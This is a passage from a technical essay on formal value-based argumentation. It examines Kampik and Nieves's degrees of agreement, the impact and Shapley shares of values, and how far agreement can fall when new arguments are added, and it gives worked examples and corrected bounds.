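Mean agreement is highest when the proposal follows the majority on each argument. Two of the three parties accept *a*, one accepts *b*, one accepts *c*, and all accept *d*, so the best proposal is again {*a*, *d*}, which gives a mean agreement of 3/4. Median agreement is also 3/4, because it could reach 1 only if two parties had the same verdict.

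### Choosing the topic

Kampik and Nieves do not discuss Hal and Carla, but the measure is easy to apply to them. In Christie's version, the life-first party accepts {*A*, *B*, *D*} and the property-first party accepts {*A*, *C*, *D*}. The scores depend on what we ask the parties to agree about:

| Topic | Minimal agreement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All four arguments | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Whether Hal was justified (*A*) | 1 | 1 |
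| Whether he must compensate Carla (*C*) | 0 | 1/2 |

With all four arguments in the topic, the parties disagree only on *B* and *C*. The proposal {*A*, *D*} differs from each party's position on one argument, so each party is 3/4 satisfied. But neither party could reach this proposal itself, and it leaves open whether Carla gets her money. If a court has to decide that question, the relevant score is 0.

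Each of these scores is a valid answer to a different question, but whoever chooses the topic can strongly influence the result. A mediator who wants to show progress can add points that nobody disputes, and an opponent of the deal can narrow the topic to the one point that divides the parties. So it makes sense for the group to fix the topic before anyone computes a score, and to include only the arguments that its decision depends on.

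### How low the scores can go

A minimal agreement of 1/2 sounds like the middle of the scale, but for Ann, Ben and Cleo it is the lowest possible score. With two or three parties, minimal agreement cannot fall below

> ⌊|*T*|/2⌋ ÷ |*T*|

which is half the size of the topic, rounded down, divided by its size. This floor is 1/2 for a topic with an even number of arguments, 1/3 for three arguments, 2/5 for five, and 0 for a single argument.

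Even if two parties differ on every argument, a proposal can side with one of them on half the arguments and with the other on the rest. If the number of arguments is odd, one party loses one more than the other.

With three parties, a proposal can follow the majority on each argument, so that a party loses only the arguments on which it stands alone. If one party loses more than half the arguments in the topic, rounded up, we can switch some of these arguments to its side until it loses exactly half, rounded up. The other parties then lose only arguments that this party wins, so neither can lose more than the remaining arguments.

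Kampik and Nieves state the floor for groups of any size. Their proof assumes that the worst case is a pair of parties of which one accepts the whole topic and the other accepts none of it. That isn't true of larger groups, as a small counterexample shows. Let *p* attack *a* and *q* attack *b*, give each argument its own value, and let the topic be {*a*, *b*}. Now take four parties:

- One has no preferences, so both attacks succeed and it accepts neither *a* nor *b*.
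- One prefers *a*'s value to *p*'s and accepts only *a*.
- One prefers *b*'s value to *q*'s and accepts only *b*.
- One has both preferences and accepts *a* and *b*.

Whatever we propose, one of the four holds exactly the opposite view, so minimal agreement is 0, although the formula gives 1/2. The problem also arises with larger topics. Suppose the topic has four arguments, and one party accepts none of them, another only the fourth, another only the first three, and another all four. Any proposal differs from some party's view on the fourth argument and at least two of the first three, so minimal agreement is 1/4. Kampik and Nieves also use the floor to limit how far agreement can fall when new arguments are added, so that limit needs the same restriction to small groups.

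The other two degrees also have floors. On each argument, at least half the parties share the majority verdict, so mean agreement is never below 1/2. With three parties, at least two share it, so the floor is 2/3. If two parties disagree about every argument, their mean agreement is 1/2, and adding a third raises it to at least 2/3, whatever the third thinks. Mean scores from groups of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

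The lowest possible median can be higher still. When three parties judge an argument, at most two of the three pairs disagree. Four arguments therefore produce at most eight disagreements, so some pair must differ on two arguments or fewer. A proposal halfway between these two parties differs from each of them on at most one argument. Median agreement among three parties on four arguments is therefore at least 3/4, which is what Ann, Ben and Cleo score. Two of their three scores are the lowest possible, and their mean of 3/4 is only a little above the lowest possible mean of 2/3.

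In another example from Kampik and Nieves, all three scores are as low as they can be. Three managers are choosing among three strategic initiatives. One wants all three, one wants two, and one wants none. Minimal agreement is 1/3, and mean and median agreement are both 2/3. Kampik and Nieves conclude that these managers should be careful about future strategy decisions. That advice is easier to justify by the scores being the lowest possible than by the figure of 2/3, which looks like fairly good agreement.

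In large groups, the choice between the degrees matters more. Suppose 999 people accept both *a* and *b*, and one person accepts neither. Median agreement is 1 and mean agreement is 0.999, but minimal agreement is 1/2. The only proposals that reach this minimum accept just one of the two arguments, so 999 people lose half of what they want so that one person's satisfaction can rise from 0 to 1/2. *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods* (2016) describes an election with the same problem, in which the thousandth voter's ballot decides which committee wins. The median, however, can overlook a dissatisfied minority. For the managers, the proposal to pursue all three initiatives reaches the best median, 2/3, although one manager gets nothing he wants. A group that needs every member's cooperation should use the minimum, and one that can act without a few of its members may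 prefer the median.

### What counts as agreement

The similarity formula gives every topic argument the same weight. Kampik and Nieves mention that one could add weights, which can change the result considerably. If compensation (*C*) makes up half the weight in Christie's version and the other three arguments share the rest equally, minimal agreement falls from 3/4 to 1/2. *How Much Do I Argue Like You?* (Brenneis, Behrendt and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance between two people's opinions using weights they set themselves. Each person states how important an argument is compared with others for the same conclusion, and statements further from the final decision count for less. This measure requires more information than a value ranking contains.

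Equal weights also lead to double counting when several arguments belong to the same dispute. *Quantifying Disagreement in Argument-based Reasoning* (Booth, Caminada and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with eight arguments in three separate clusters, one of four arguments and two of two. Within each cluster, the verdict on one argument settles the others. Two people who disagree about the large cluster differ on four arguments, and so do two people who disagree about both small ones. Booth and colleagues think the first pair is closer, because a single change of mind would settle their dispute. So they group arguments into *issues*, whose members always receive the same verdict or always receive opposite ones, and count the issues on which people differ.

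In Christie's version, *B* and *C* form one issue, since each party accepts exactly one of them. A proposal can then no longer compromise by leaving out both. By the same definition, *A* and *D* also form one issue, because both parties always accept them. The parties therefore agree on one of two issues, and minimal agreement falls from 3/4 to 1/2. This seems closer to the real situation, in which Hal either owes compensation or does not. But it is odd to treat *A* and *D* as one issue, since *A* is about saving one's life with someone else's property and *D* is about being too poor to pay.

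The formula also counts it as agreement when both parties leave out an argument. This is reasonable when both have considered a proposal and turned it down, but it makes the score easy to inflate. If the tax debate gains eight arguments that everyone rejects, the similarity between the two verdicts rises from 0 to 8/10 and minimal agreement from 1/2 to 9/10, although the parties are no closer on taxes.

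Kampik and Nieves define a second similarity that avoids this. It divides the number of topic arguments that both parties accept by the number that at least one of them accepts. With this version, the eight extra arguments do not change the score in the tax debate, but adding eight arguments that everyone accepts would still raise it. The best proposals may also contain conflicting arguments. For Ann, Ben and Cleo, minimal agreement remains 1/2, but only {*a*, *b*, *d*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} reach it, and *a* and *b* attack each other.

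A party that leaves an argument out may have rejected it, because it accepts an argument that defeats it, or may be undecided. Booth and colleagues give the example of three rival explanations of global warming, namely volcanoes, the sun and human activity. One diplomat accepts human activity and rejects the other two, while another is undecided about all three. The similarity formula gives 2/3, because both leave out volcanoes and the sun. One of the distances Booth and colleagues propose places acceptance twice as far from rejection as either is from indecision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the diplomats would then score 1/2, since they are half the maximum distance apart on each explanation. Brenneis and colleagues likewise require that an opposite opinion count as further away than no opinion.

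This problem can arise only if a ranking has gaps or if all the arguments in a cycle of attacks promote the same value. Otherwise a party rejects every argument it does not accept.

If a party has several extensions, the measure uses the one closest to the proposal. Suppose a third person with no preference between equality and enterprise joins the tax debate. This person has two extensions, {*R*} and {*L*}, and so is fully satisfied with either policy. The proposal {*R*} gives the three people satisfactions of 1, 0 and 1. Median agreement is therefore perfect, even though the first two people disagree completely and the third has no preference.

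This makes sense if the person is undecided because they would be happy with either policy. Someone who is still thinking about it may later object, and the score does not reflect that risk. A more cautious method would use the grounded extension, which is empty for this person. The person would then be only half satisfied with either policy, and median agreement would be 1/2. The choice of method also affects measurements of how much a single value contributes, because deleting a party's preferences can give that party more extensions to choose from.

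### Searching for the best proposal

Kampik and Nieves note that computing the degrees can take a long time, because the definitions require a search through all subsets of a topic's arguments. A topic of 20 arguments has about a million subsets, and a topic of 40 has about a trillion. Kampik and Nieves leave open how hard the problem is in general, but results from voting theory answer much of this question.

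If each party has a single verdict, following the majority on each argument maximizes mean agreement, so no search is needed. *PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting* (2014) makes the same point about electing a committee of fixed size, where choosing the candidates with the most votes minimizes the sum of the distances to all ballots.

Minimal agreement is much harder to compute. It amounts to *Closest String*, the problem of finding a string whose largest Hamming distance to any string on a list is as small as possible. *Approximation and Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting* (2016) describes this as a classical NP-complete problem, and it remains NP-complete when the strings consist only of zeros and ones. Any list of such strings can arise from a value-based dispute in which each topic argument has its own attacker, as in the counterexample with *p* and *q*, and each party protects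 the arguments marked 1 in its string. A fast general method for minimal agreement would therefore also solve Closest String. However, efficient methods can come as close to the smallest distance as one likes, and a topic with a dozen arguments has only 4,096 subsets, which a computer can check immediately.

### Honest reporting

The scores are only as reliable as the rankings people report. Kampik and Nieves assume that nobody acts strategically, which they call a key limitation of their work. How much this assumption matters depends on which degree of agreement the group uses to choose a verdict.

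In another example with the topic {*a*, *b*}, one person accepts neither argument, while Eve and Finn accept only *a*. If everyone is honest, accepting nothing and accepting only *a* both give a minimal agreement of 1/2, so the group might choose either. But Eve can claim to accept *b* as well, by pretending to prefer *b*'s value to *q*'s. Her reported satisfaction with accepting nothing would then be 0, and the only proposal to reach 1/2 would be {*a*}, the one she wanted.

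Eve would gain nothing from a false report if the group maximised the mean. When the majority decides each argument separately, a false report can only move the verdict on that argument away from what the person thinks. The mean is therefore safer than the minimum against false reports, at least if each party has a single verdict.

People can also influence the result by withholding arguments. Nieves (2019), in *Approximating agreements in formal argumentation dialogues*, studied a dialogue game in which players have private information and can use what others reveal. He showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a player can establish a desired conclusion by revealing some of their private information. This may make the best strategy hard to find in a large dispute, but it offers little protection in a small one, where a player can try every option.

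## How much one value changes the agreement

The degrees of agreement show how far Ann, Ben and Cleo agree, but not which values keep them apart. Kampik and Nieves find this out by deleting preferences. For a given value, they remove every preference that involves it from every party's ranking, compute the degree of agreement again, and compare:

> impact of a value = agreement with all preferences − agreement without the preferences involving that value

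A negative impact means that these preferences reduce agreement, and a positive one means that they increase it. Each value has three impacts, one each for the minimal, mean and median degrees.

Everything else stays the same when a value is removed, including the arguments, their labels, the attacks, the topic and the preferences between other values. For example, someone who ranks life above liberty and liberty above order also ranks life above order, and still does after liberty is removed.

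Removing a value in this way means that people no longer rank it above or below any other value, though they may still care about it. An attack succeeds when a party has no preference between the two arguments' values, so removing a value can make a failed attack succeed but cannot make a successful attack fail.

Christie's version of the insulin case shows the difference. If we delete the preferences involving life, neither party has any preferences left, because the only other value is property. All three attacks then succeed, and both parties accept {*B*, *D*}. If both parties instead give life no weight, they rank it last and accept {*A*, *C*, *D*}. They agree completely either way, but in the first case they reject the argument that Hal was justified, and in the second they accept it.

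### The four-argument example

Ann prefers *a*'s value to *b*'s, Ben has the opposite preference, and Cleo prefers *c*'s value to *d*'s. Kampik and Nieves work out the impact of *b*'s value by removing it. Ann and Ben then have no preferences, and each has two extensions, {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *d*}. Cleo still accepts {*a*, *c*, *d*}. The proposal {*a*, *d*} now satisfies Ann and Ben fully and Cleo to degree 3/4, so minimal agreement is 3/4, mean agreement is 11/12 and median agreement is 1.

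The same method gives the impacts of the other three values:

| Value removed | Minimal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (degree of agreement) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| *a*'s or *b*'s (impact) | −1/4 | −1/6 | −1/4 |
| *c*'s or *d*'s (impact) | −1/4 | −1/12 | −1/4 |

The values of *a* and *b* have the same impact because removing either one deletes the same two preferences, Ann's and Ben's. Removing the value of *c* or *d* deletes only Cleo's preference. Cleo can then accept {*a*, *d*}, as Ann does, or {*b*, *d*}, as Ben does. The proposal {*d*} gives everyone a satisfaction of 3/4, and {*a*, *d*} raises the mean to 5/6 and the median to 1.

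Kampik and Nieves also define the impact of a value on the similarity between two people's verdicts. Their formula deletes only one person's preferences, but their example deletes both people's. The figures below follow the example.

| Pair | Similarity now | Impact of *a*'s or *b*'s value | Impact of *c*'s or *d*'s value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Ann and Cleo | 3/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
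| Ben and Cleo | 1/4 | −1/2 | −3/4 |

For Ben and Cleo, Cleo's preference for *c*'s value over *d*'s matters most, although Ben has no opinion about either. This preference leads her to accept *c*, which defeats *b*, the argument Ben wants to keep. A mediator who compared only their rankings would find no pair of values they rank differently.

Some of these impacts depend on counting Ann and Ben as fully satisfied with {*a*, *d*} once *b*'s value is gone. If we use the grounded extension instead, each of them accepts only *d* and is undecided about *a* and *b*. The impact of *b*'s value on mean agreement then shrinks from −1/6 to −1/12, the same as the impact of *c*'s value, and the impact of *c*'s value on median agreement disappears. So *a*'s and *b*'s values lower the mean more than *c*'s and *d*'s only if we count an undecided person as satisfied.

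### Sharing out the disagreement

The four impacts on minimal agreement add up to −1, but deleting all preferences at once raises minimal agreement by only 1/2, from 1/2 to 1. The sum is too large in magnitude because every preference ranks two values, and removing either value deletes the preference. Ann and Ben's conflict is therefore counted twice, once against *a*'s value and once against *b*'s.

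Mean agreement has the same problem. Its impacts add up to −1/2, while deleting everything changes it by 1/4. For median agreement, the impacts add up to −1 and the actual change is again 1/4, so the sum includes the same loss four times. Median agreement stays at 1 unless both conflicts are present, so removing any one of the four values restores it to 1.

Kampik and Nieves suggest the *Shapley value* as a possible refinement but do not work it out. It comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Each participant's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined.

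Here the members are the values of the dispute. We start with no preferences and add the values one at a time, and a preference takes effect once both of its values are in. *a*'s value changes nothing if it joins before *b*'s. If it joins after *b*'s, it brings in Ann's and Ben's preferences, which lower minimal agreement by 1/4. This happens in half of the 24 possible orders, so its share is −1/8. The other shares follow in the same way:

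| Value | Minimal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*'s | −1/8 | −1/12 | −1/16 |
| *b*'s | −1/8 | −1/12 | −1/16 |
| *c*'s | −1/8 | −1/24 | −1/16 |
| *d*'s | −1/8 | −1/24 | −1/16 |
| Sum | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Each sum equals the degree of agreement minus 1. This is true in every dispute, because parties without preferences all have the same defeat graph. They can all reach the same verdict, so agreement starts at 1. The Shapley shares therefore divide the group's shortfall from full agreement among the values.

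We can also divide the loss among the members' preferences. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) similarly uses a Shapley measure to divide a single argument's loss of acceptability among the attacks on it. Averaged over every order in which the three preferences can be added, Cleo's accounts for 7/24 of the loss in minimal agreement, Ben's for 4/24 and Ann's for 1/24. These also add up to 1/2. The shares for the values could not distinguish Ann from Ben, because both rank the same two values. Ann's preference lowers agreement only a little because she accepts {*a*, *d*}, which is close to Cleo's verdict, while Ben's verdict is far from Cleo's.

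Computing the Shapley value takes more work than removing one value at a time. With *k* values, there are 2^*k* sets to consider, and each requires its own search for the best proposal. Four values give 16 sets, and 20 values give about a million.

### Values that create agreement

So far, every value has reduced agreement. But a value can also hold a group together. Suppose Nora and Omar are discussing whether their town should close a street to cars:

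- *x* (safety): The town should close the street, because children cross it on the way to school.
- *y* (trade): It should stay open, because the shops would lose customers who drive.
- *p* (tourism): The shops would not suffer, because a street without cars would attract visitors.
- *q* (quiet): The town should not count on more visitors, because they would disturb the residents.

Argument *y* attacks *x*, *p* attacks *y*, and *q* attacks *p*. Nora and Omar both rank safety above trade. Nora also ranks tourism above quiet, while Omar has no preference between those two. The topic is *x* alone.

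Nora and Omar both accept *x*, because *y*'s attack fails for anyone who ranks safety above trade. If we remove safety from the rankings, this attack succeeds unless something defeats *y*. For Nora, *p* survives *q*'s attack and defeats *y*, so she still accepts *x*. For Omar, *q* defeats *p*, so nothing defeats *y*, and *y* defeats *x*. Minimal agreement falls from 1 to 0, so safety has an impact of +1 on minimal agreement and +1/2 on the mean.

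Nora and Omar disagree about tourism all along, but the disagreement doesn't affect the decision because they share a view of safety. Trade also has an impact of +1, since removing it deletes the same preference. Tourism and quiet have an impact of 0.

Removing values one at a time can also show no impact even when members disagree. Suppose Omar has no preferences. He then rejects *x* and Nora accepts it, so minimal agreement is 0, yet all four values have an impact of 0. Nora has two independent grounds for accepting *x*: safety outweighs trade, and visitors would make up for the lost customers. Whichever value we remove, one of these grounds remains, so she still disagrees with Omar.

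The Shapley shares differ from the impacts in both cases:

| Value | Both rank safety above trade: impact | Shapley share | Omar has no preferences: impact | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +1 | +1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Trade | +1 | +1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Tourism | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Quiet | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |

In the first case, the shares for tourism and quiet are negative because they include orders in which those two values are added before safety and trade. The Shapley share is therefore useful as a warning that Nora and Omar would disagree if safety were no longer at stake. But tourism's negative share doesn't mean that tourism divides them today, since removing it would not change their agreement on *x*.

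A value can have a positive impact only if the dispute has at least three values. With only two values, removing either one deletes every preference and brings agreement to 1, so neither value can have a positive impact.

### What each method guarantees

Researchers have faced the same choice when measuring the influence of a single argument. In *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) study how much one argument contributes to the final strength of another in graphs where arguments can support as well as attack each other. Each argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, which its attackers lower and its supporters raise to give its final strength.

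They compare four methods. The first removes the argument and records the change. The second does the same after cutting off anything that attacks or supports the argument, to measure only the argument's own strength. The third is the Shapley value, and the fourth is the gradient, the rate of change when the argument's initial strength changes very slightly.

| Method | Matches the effect of removal | Contributions add up to the total change | Gives the right direction for small changes in strength |
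|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | yes | no | no |
| Removal without outside help | no | no | no |
| Shapley | no | yes | no |
| Gradient | no | no | yes |

These results cover graphs without cycles and five ways of computing final strength. All four methods also satisfy the condition that an argument contributes nothing if no path of attacks and supports leads from it to the argument in question.

In one of their examples, some of the effect is counted twice, as it is with the impacts of values. Argument *b* attacks *a*, *c* supports *b*, and all three start at 0.5. Under one common rule, the support raises *b* to 0.75, and the attack then lowers *a* to 0.125, a fall of 0.375. Removing *b* undoes the whole fall, and removing *c* undoes 0.125 of it. The two contributions add up to −0.5 because *c* affects *a* only through *b*, so its 0.125 is included in both. The Shapley value gives *b* −0.3125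 and *c* −0.0625, which add up to the actual fall.

Removal can also understate a contribution. Under some rules, if two attackers both have strength 1, either alone can reduce the target as far as possible. Removing one then changes nothing, so both get a contribution of 0, as Nora's two grounds did. In a third example, with ten equally strong supporters, removing one has almost no effect, but the Shapley value gives each about 0.05.

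No method can always match the effect of removal and also add up, because matching that effect exactly fixes every contribution, and the examples show that these numbers may not add up. The same reasoning applies to values. The impact is the right measure for finding out what would happen if the group set a value aside, while the Shapley share is the right one for dividing the present disagreement among its sources. Kampik and Nieves's measure gives only the effect of setting a value aside, so adding up or averaging its results across values makes little sense.

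A value often covers several arguments, so its impact is more like that of a set of arguments than that of a single argument. Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2025) extend the four methods to sets in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*. In their opening example, removing either of two arguments strengthens a third, so each counts against it, but removing both weakens it, so together they count in its favour. They find that such reversals are possible with both kinds of removal and with the Shapley value. The only method they test that rules out these reversals is based on the largest gradient in the set.

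This is a reason not to estimate a value's impact from the separate effects of its arguments. The same caution applies to removing several values. For Nora and Omar, safety has an impact of +1 and tourism has an impact of 0, but removing both values leaves them in full agreement, because they then both reject *x*. A mediator who plans to set aside two values should compute the effect of removing them together.

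### Random graphs and real disputes

Kampik and Nieves used random graphs to test how large the impact of a value usually is. Each graph had between 5 and 20 arguments, each with its own value. An argument could attack up to three others, and each attack had a 50% chance of being included. Three agents had five preferences each, all chosen to make some attack fail. For each graph size, Kampik and Nieves generated 30 graphs, picked a random value from those whose argument had an attacker, and measured its impact on the three degrees of agreement.

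They compared each impact with the largest change possible from the starting score. Agreement of 0.5, for example, can change by at most 0.5. On this scale, the average impact was typically no more than 10% and never above 20%, even for minimal agreement. In the four-argument example, each value's impact on minimal agreement is 50% on the same scale, so a single case can be far from the average.

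The averages leave out the sign of the impact, so they do not show how often a value helped the agents agree. The effect of topic size is also unclear, because Kampik and Nieves first write that impact tends to fall in larger graphs if topic size is "independent of the number of arguments", and then that the trend is less clear in that same case. Another version of their text has "proportional to" in the first sentence, which matches their plots and is probably what they meant.

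The design of the test may explain part of this trend. Three agents hold five preferences each, and these 15 preferences mention 30 values, counting repeats. Each value appears six times on average when there are 5 values, but only 1.5 times when there are 20. In a large graph, a randomly chosen value may therefore appear in no preference, in which case its impact is zero whatever the topic.

Real disputes usually have fewer values than arguments. The city development dispute, for example, has six arguments but only three values. Take the sustainability-first and traffic-first parties, whose rankings are opposite. They disagree on four of the six arguments, so minimal and mean agreement are both 2/3. Removing each value in turn gives these results:

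| Value | Impact on minimal agreement | Impact on mean agreement | Shapley share (same for both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | −1/12 | −1/12 |
| Economics | −1/6 | −1/4 | −1/6 |
| Traffic | 0 | −1/12 | −1/12 |
| Sum | −1/6 | −5/12 | −1/3 |

Economics has the largest impact, although both parties rank it in the middle and differ most about the other two values. On the scale that Kampik and Nieves use, its impact is 25% for minimal agreement and 37.5% for mean agreement. Removing economics affects the value comparisons in four of the six attacks, because two arguments rest on it and the parties rank it against both other values. One hand-picked dispute does not refute an average, but it shows why a simulation that gives each argument its own value may underestimate the impact of values that cover several arguments.

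However, most of the agreement gained by removing economics comes from arguments that neither party can decide. Without those preferences, every attack in the ring of *a*, *d* and *b* succeeds. One party accepts only *f* and the other accepts *e* and *f*. They match on five arguments, but on three of these only because neither can decide.

In disputes with only two values, which Bench-Capon considers common, the measure gives both values the same score. Removing either one deletes all preferences, so each has an impact equal to the whole shortfall from full agreement, and the Shapley value assigns half the shortfall to each. An analyst can learn more from such a dispute by dividing the shortfall among the parties' preferences, or by splitting a broad value into narrower ones, such as Hal's life and Carla's life.

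### Agreement, decisions and importance

A value can decide what a group does without affecting how much its members agree. Suppose the only topic in Christie's version of the insulin case is whether Hal was justified (*A*). Both parties accept *A*, so agreement is 1. Without any preferences, both reject *A*, and agreement is still 1. Life therefore has an impact of 0 on agreement, even though removing it reverses the verdict.

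A value can also change the level of agreement without changing the group's choice. In the four-argument example, *c*'s value lowers agreement by 1/12, but {*a*, *d*} is the best proposal for the mean with or without it. Finding out whether a value affects the outcome therefore requires comparing the best proposals as well as their scores.

The impact of a value also doesn't measure how important the value is morally. In Coleman's version, a man may die without insulin, yet life has an impact of 0 because both parties accept *A* and *C* whether or not they rank life against property. A value that everyone ranks first may have no impact, or a positive one, because nobody disputes it.

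A large negative impact is likewise no reason to give up a value. Any group can raise its score to 1 by giving up all its preferences, whatever the resulting verdict. The measure can help a mediator decide which values to discuss first, which is close to the use Kampik and Nieves propose. Whether people should then change their rankings depends on their reasons for them, which the model does not include.

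## Whether an agreement survives new arguments

A group that acts on a partial agreement needs to know whether the agreement will last. Kampik and Nieves think such an agreement is enough only if the parties are likely to stand by it, barring drastic changes. The degrees of agreement measure only how far the parties agree at one moment, and a new argument can change them. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, point out that people with limited information can reach a consensus even when they would fundamentally disagree if they had full information.

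### Debates that only grow

Kampik and Nieves study debates in which people add arguments but change nothing else. They call the enlarged dispute a *normal expansion* of the original one. The parties remain the same, and these rules apply:

- Old arguments keep their values, and the attacks between them stay as they were. Every new attack involves at least one new argument.
- New arguments may bring new values, which each party may rank against the old values and against each other.
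- Nobody may drop, reverse or add a preference between two old values.
- The topic may gain new arguments, but it may not gain old ones or lose any.

Each stage of the dispute about Hal's insulin was a normal expansion of the one before.

The third rule stops people from filling gaps in their rankings. Suppose someone has never compared equality with enterprise, and a new argument brings in health. This person cannot rank health below equality and above enterprise, because equality would then rank above enterprise, which is a new preference between old values. Normal expansions therefore cannot represent someone who settles a ranking while arguing or notices that two old arguments conflict.

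Withdrawing an argument is easier to represent. Kampik and Nieves suggest adding a dummy argument that attacks the unwanted one. In a value-based dispute, the dummy needs a value that no party ranks below the target's.

### When a party keeps its verdict

The main tool for predicting what happens next is a principle called *weak cautious monotony*. For a value-based dispute it comes to this:

If no new argument defeats any argument in a party's extension, the party has an extension in the enlarged dispute that contains all of the old one.

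Preferred extensions satisfy the principle. The old extension contains no internal defeats, and a normal expansion cannot create any, because it does not change the attacks or preferences among old arguments. If no new argument defeats a member, then any argument that does is an old one, which the extension already defeats. The old extension is therefore still admissible. As Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2014) note in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Dung proved that every admissible set is part of some preferred extension.

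Some rules for reaching verdicts lack this property. A *stage extension* is a conflict-free set that, together with everything it attacks, covers as much of the graph as possible. If *a* and *b* attack each other, {*a*} and {*b*} are both stage extensions. Kampik and Nieves then add a self-attacking argument *c*, which *b* also attacks. Now {*b*} covers all three arguments and {*a*} covers only two, so {*a*} is no longer a stage extension, although nothing new attacks *a*.

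One can say more about a party whose ranking is complete, as long as no cycle of attacks stays within a single value. A single new argument can then have only three effects:

- The party rejects the new argument, and its verdict stays the same.
- The party accepts the new argument, which defeats nothing the party accepted before. The verdict gains this argument and otherwise stays the same.
- The party accepts the new argument, which defeats something the party accepted before. The party has to give up at least that argument.

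The first case needs a proof because a rejected argument might still affect which other arguments are accepted. Such a party's accepted arguments always defeat every argument it rejects. If it rejects the new argument, it accepts only old arguments, and these defeat every other old argument. Only one set of old arguments can do this without any member defeating another, and that is the set the party accepted before the new argument was added.

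Cayrol and colleagues call these three changes conservative, expansive and altering. They list four others, including a destructive change, which leaves the party with nothing to accept. All four involve a party with several extensions or an empty one, so they arise only if a ranking has gaps or all the arguments in a cycle promote the same value.

### A guarantee of full agreement

Kampik and Nieves use cautious monotony to prove that some agreements last. When each party has an extension that contains the whole topic, all three degrees of agreement are 1. They stay at 1 if the topic doesn't change and no new argument defeats a member of these extensions, because each party can still accept the whole topic.

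As stated, the guarantee covers few real agreements, because a topic often includes rival options. If everyone in the tax debate ranks equality first, they all accept *R* (taxes should rise) and reject *L* (taxes should fall). The guarantee doesn't cover this complete agreement, because nobody accepts the whole topic.

The same proof also covers the more general case in which the parties share a verdict on the topic and each has an admissible set that contains the topic arguments in that verdict and defeats the other topic arguments. If no new argument defeats a member of these sets, each party can keep its set and therefore the verdict. In the tax debate, {*R*} is such a set for everyone, so the agreement lasts until someone finds an argument that defeats *R*.

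The broader guarantee also explains why both parties still agreed that Hal was justified after Christie's objection. The life-first party relies on {*A*} and the property-first party relies on {*A*, *C*}, and the objection defeats neither set. A group can therefore judge how secure its agreement is by looking at the arguments each member relies on.

### New arguments that create agreement

New arguments can also increase agreement. In an example from Kampik and Nieves, *a* and *b* attack each other, *b* also attacks *c*, and the topic is {*a*, *b*}. We can read *a* and *b* as arguments for two possible clinic sites. One party prefers *a*'s value to *b*'s and accepts {*a*, *c*}. The other has the opposite preference and accepts {*b*}. They disagree about both topic arguments, so all three degrees of agreement are 1/2.

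Then someone adds *d*, which attacks *a*, perhaps by pointing out that the first site floods. Neither party ranks *a*'s value above *d*'s, so *d* defeats *a* for both. Nothing else defeats *b*, so both parties now accept {*b*, *d*}. With *d* also in the topic, agreement rises from 1/2 to 1. The first party still prefers *a*'s value to *b*'s, but it can no longer accept *a* because *d* defeats it.

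If the first party had ranked *a*'s value above *d*'s, it would have accepted {*a*, *c*, *d*}. Minimal agreement on the enlarged topic would then be 2/3, up from 1/2, but only because both parties accept *d*. They would be as divided about the sites as before.

### How far agreement can fall

Kampik and Nieves also try to limit the damage when a group starts with partial agreement or enlarges its topic. Let *m* be the number of arguments in the new topic, and *s* the number of old topic arguments that everyone accepts. If no new argument defeats anyone's extension, their formula allows minimal agreement to fall by at most

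> 1 − (⌊*m*/2⌋ + *s*) ÷ *m*

The formula is wrong even for two people. Suppose they agree that their town should build a library (*a*), the only argument in the topic. Someone then proposes opening it on Sundays (*x*), and someone else objects that the staff should have Sundays off (*y*). Argument *y* attacks *x*, and *x* joins the topic. One person ranks *x*'s value above *y*'s and accepts *a*, *x* and *y*. The other ranks neither value above the other and accepts only *a* and *y*.

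Nothing new attacks *a*, so the condition holds. With *m* = 2 and *s* = 1, the formula gives a maximum fall of 0. But minimal agreement falls from 1 to 1/2, because the two people now disagree about one of the two topic arguments, so any proposal contradicts one of them on at least one argument.

The formula mistakenly counts some agreement twice. The term ⌊*m*/2⌋ is the lower bound on minimal agreement for the whole topic, including the *s* arguments that everyone accepts, and the formula then adds *s* again. It can therefore give a negative limit, although a fall cannot be smaller than 0. For example, if two people accept both arguments of a topic that does not change, the result is −1/2.

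To repair the bound, we apply the floor only to the arguments that may be in dispute. Suppose *s* of the *m* topic arguments remain accepted by all. A proposal that includes them matches every party on all *s*. With two or three parties, we can choose the rest of the proposal so that it matches each party on at least ⌊(*m* − *s*)/2⌋ of the other arguments. Minimal agreement is then at least (*s* + ⌊(*m* − *s*)/2⌋) ÷ *m*. It was at most 1 before, so for two or three parties

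> fall ≤ ⌈(*m* − *s*)/2⌉ ÷ *m*

In a larger group, every proposal may go against some party on all the remaining arguments. Only the *s* matches are then certain, so for any number of parties

> fall ≤ (*m* − *s*) ÷ *m*

The table compares the limits.

| Topic arguments (*m*) | Accepted by all (*s*) | Original formula | Two or three parties | Any number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
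| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 3 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 4 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For two or three parties, the original formula is right only if *s* is 0, or if *s* is 1 and *m* is odd. Otherwise it overestimates stability.

Neither repaired limit can be lowered in general. The library example reaches the first. For the second, suppose four people agree on the library, and the topic gains two new proposals, each with its own objection. One person accepts both proposals, one accepts neither, and the other two each accept a different one. Whatever position the group takes on the two proposals, someone disagrees with it on both. Minimal agreement therefore falls from 1 to 1/3, and this fall of 2/3 is the largest the limit allows for *m* = 3 and *s* = 1.

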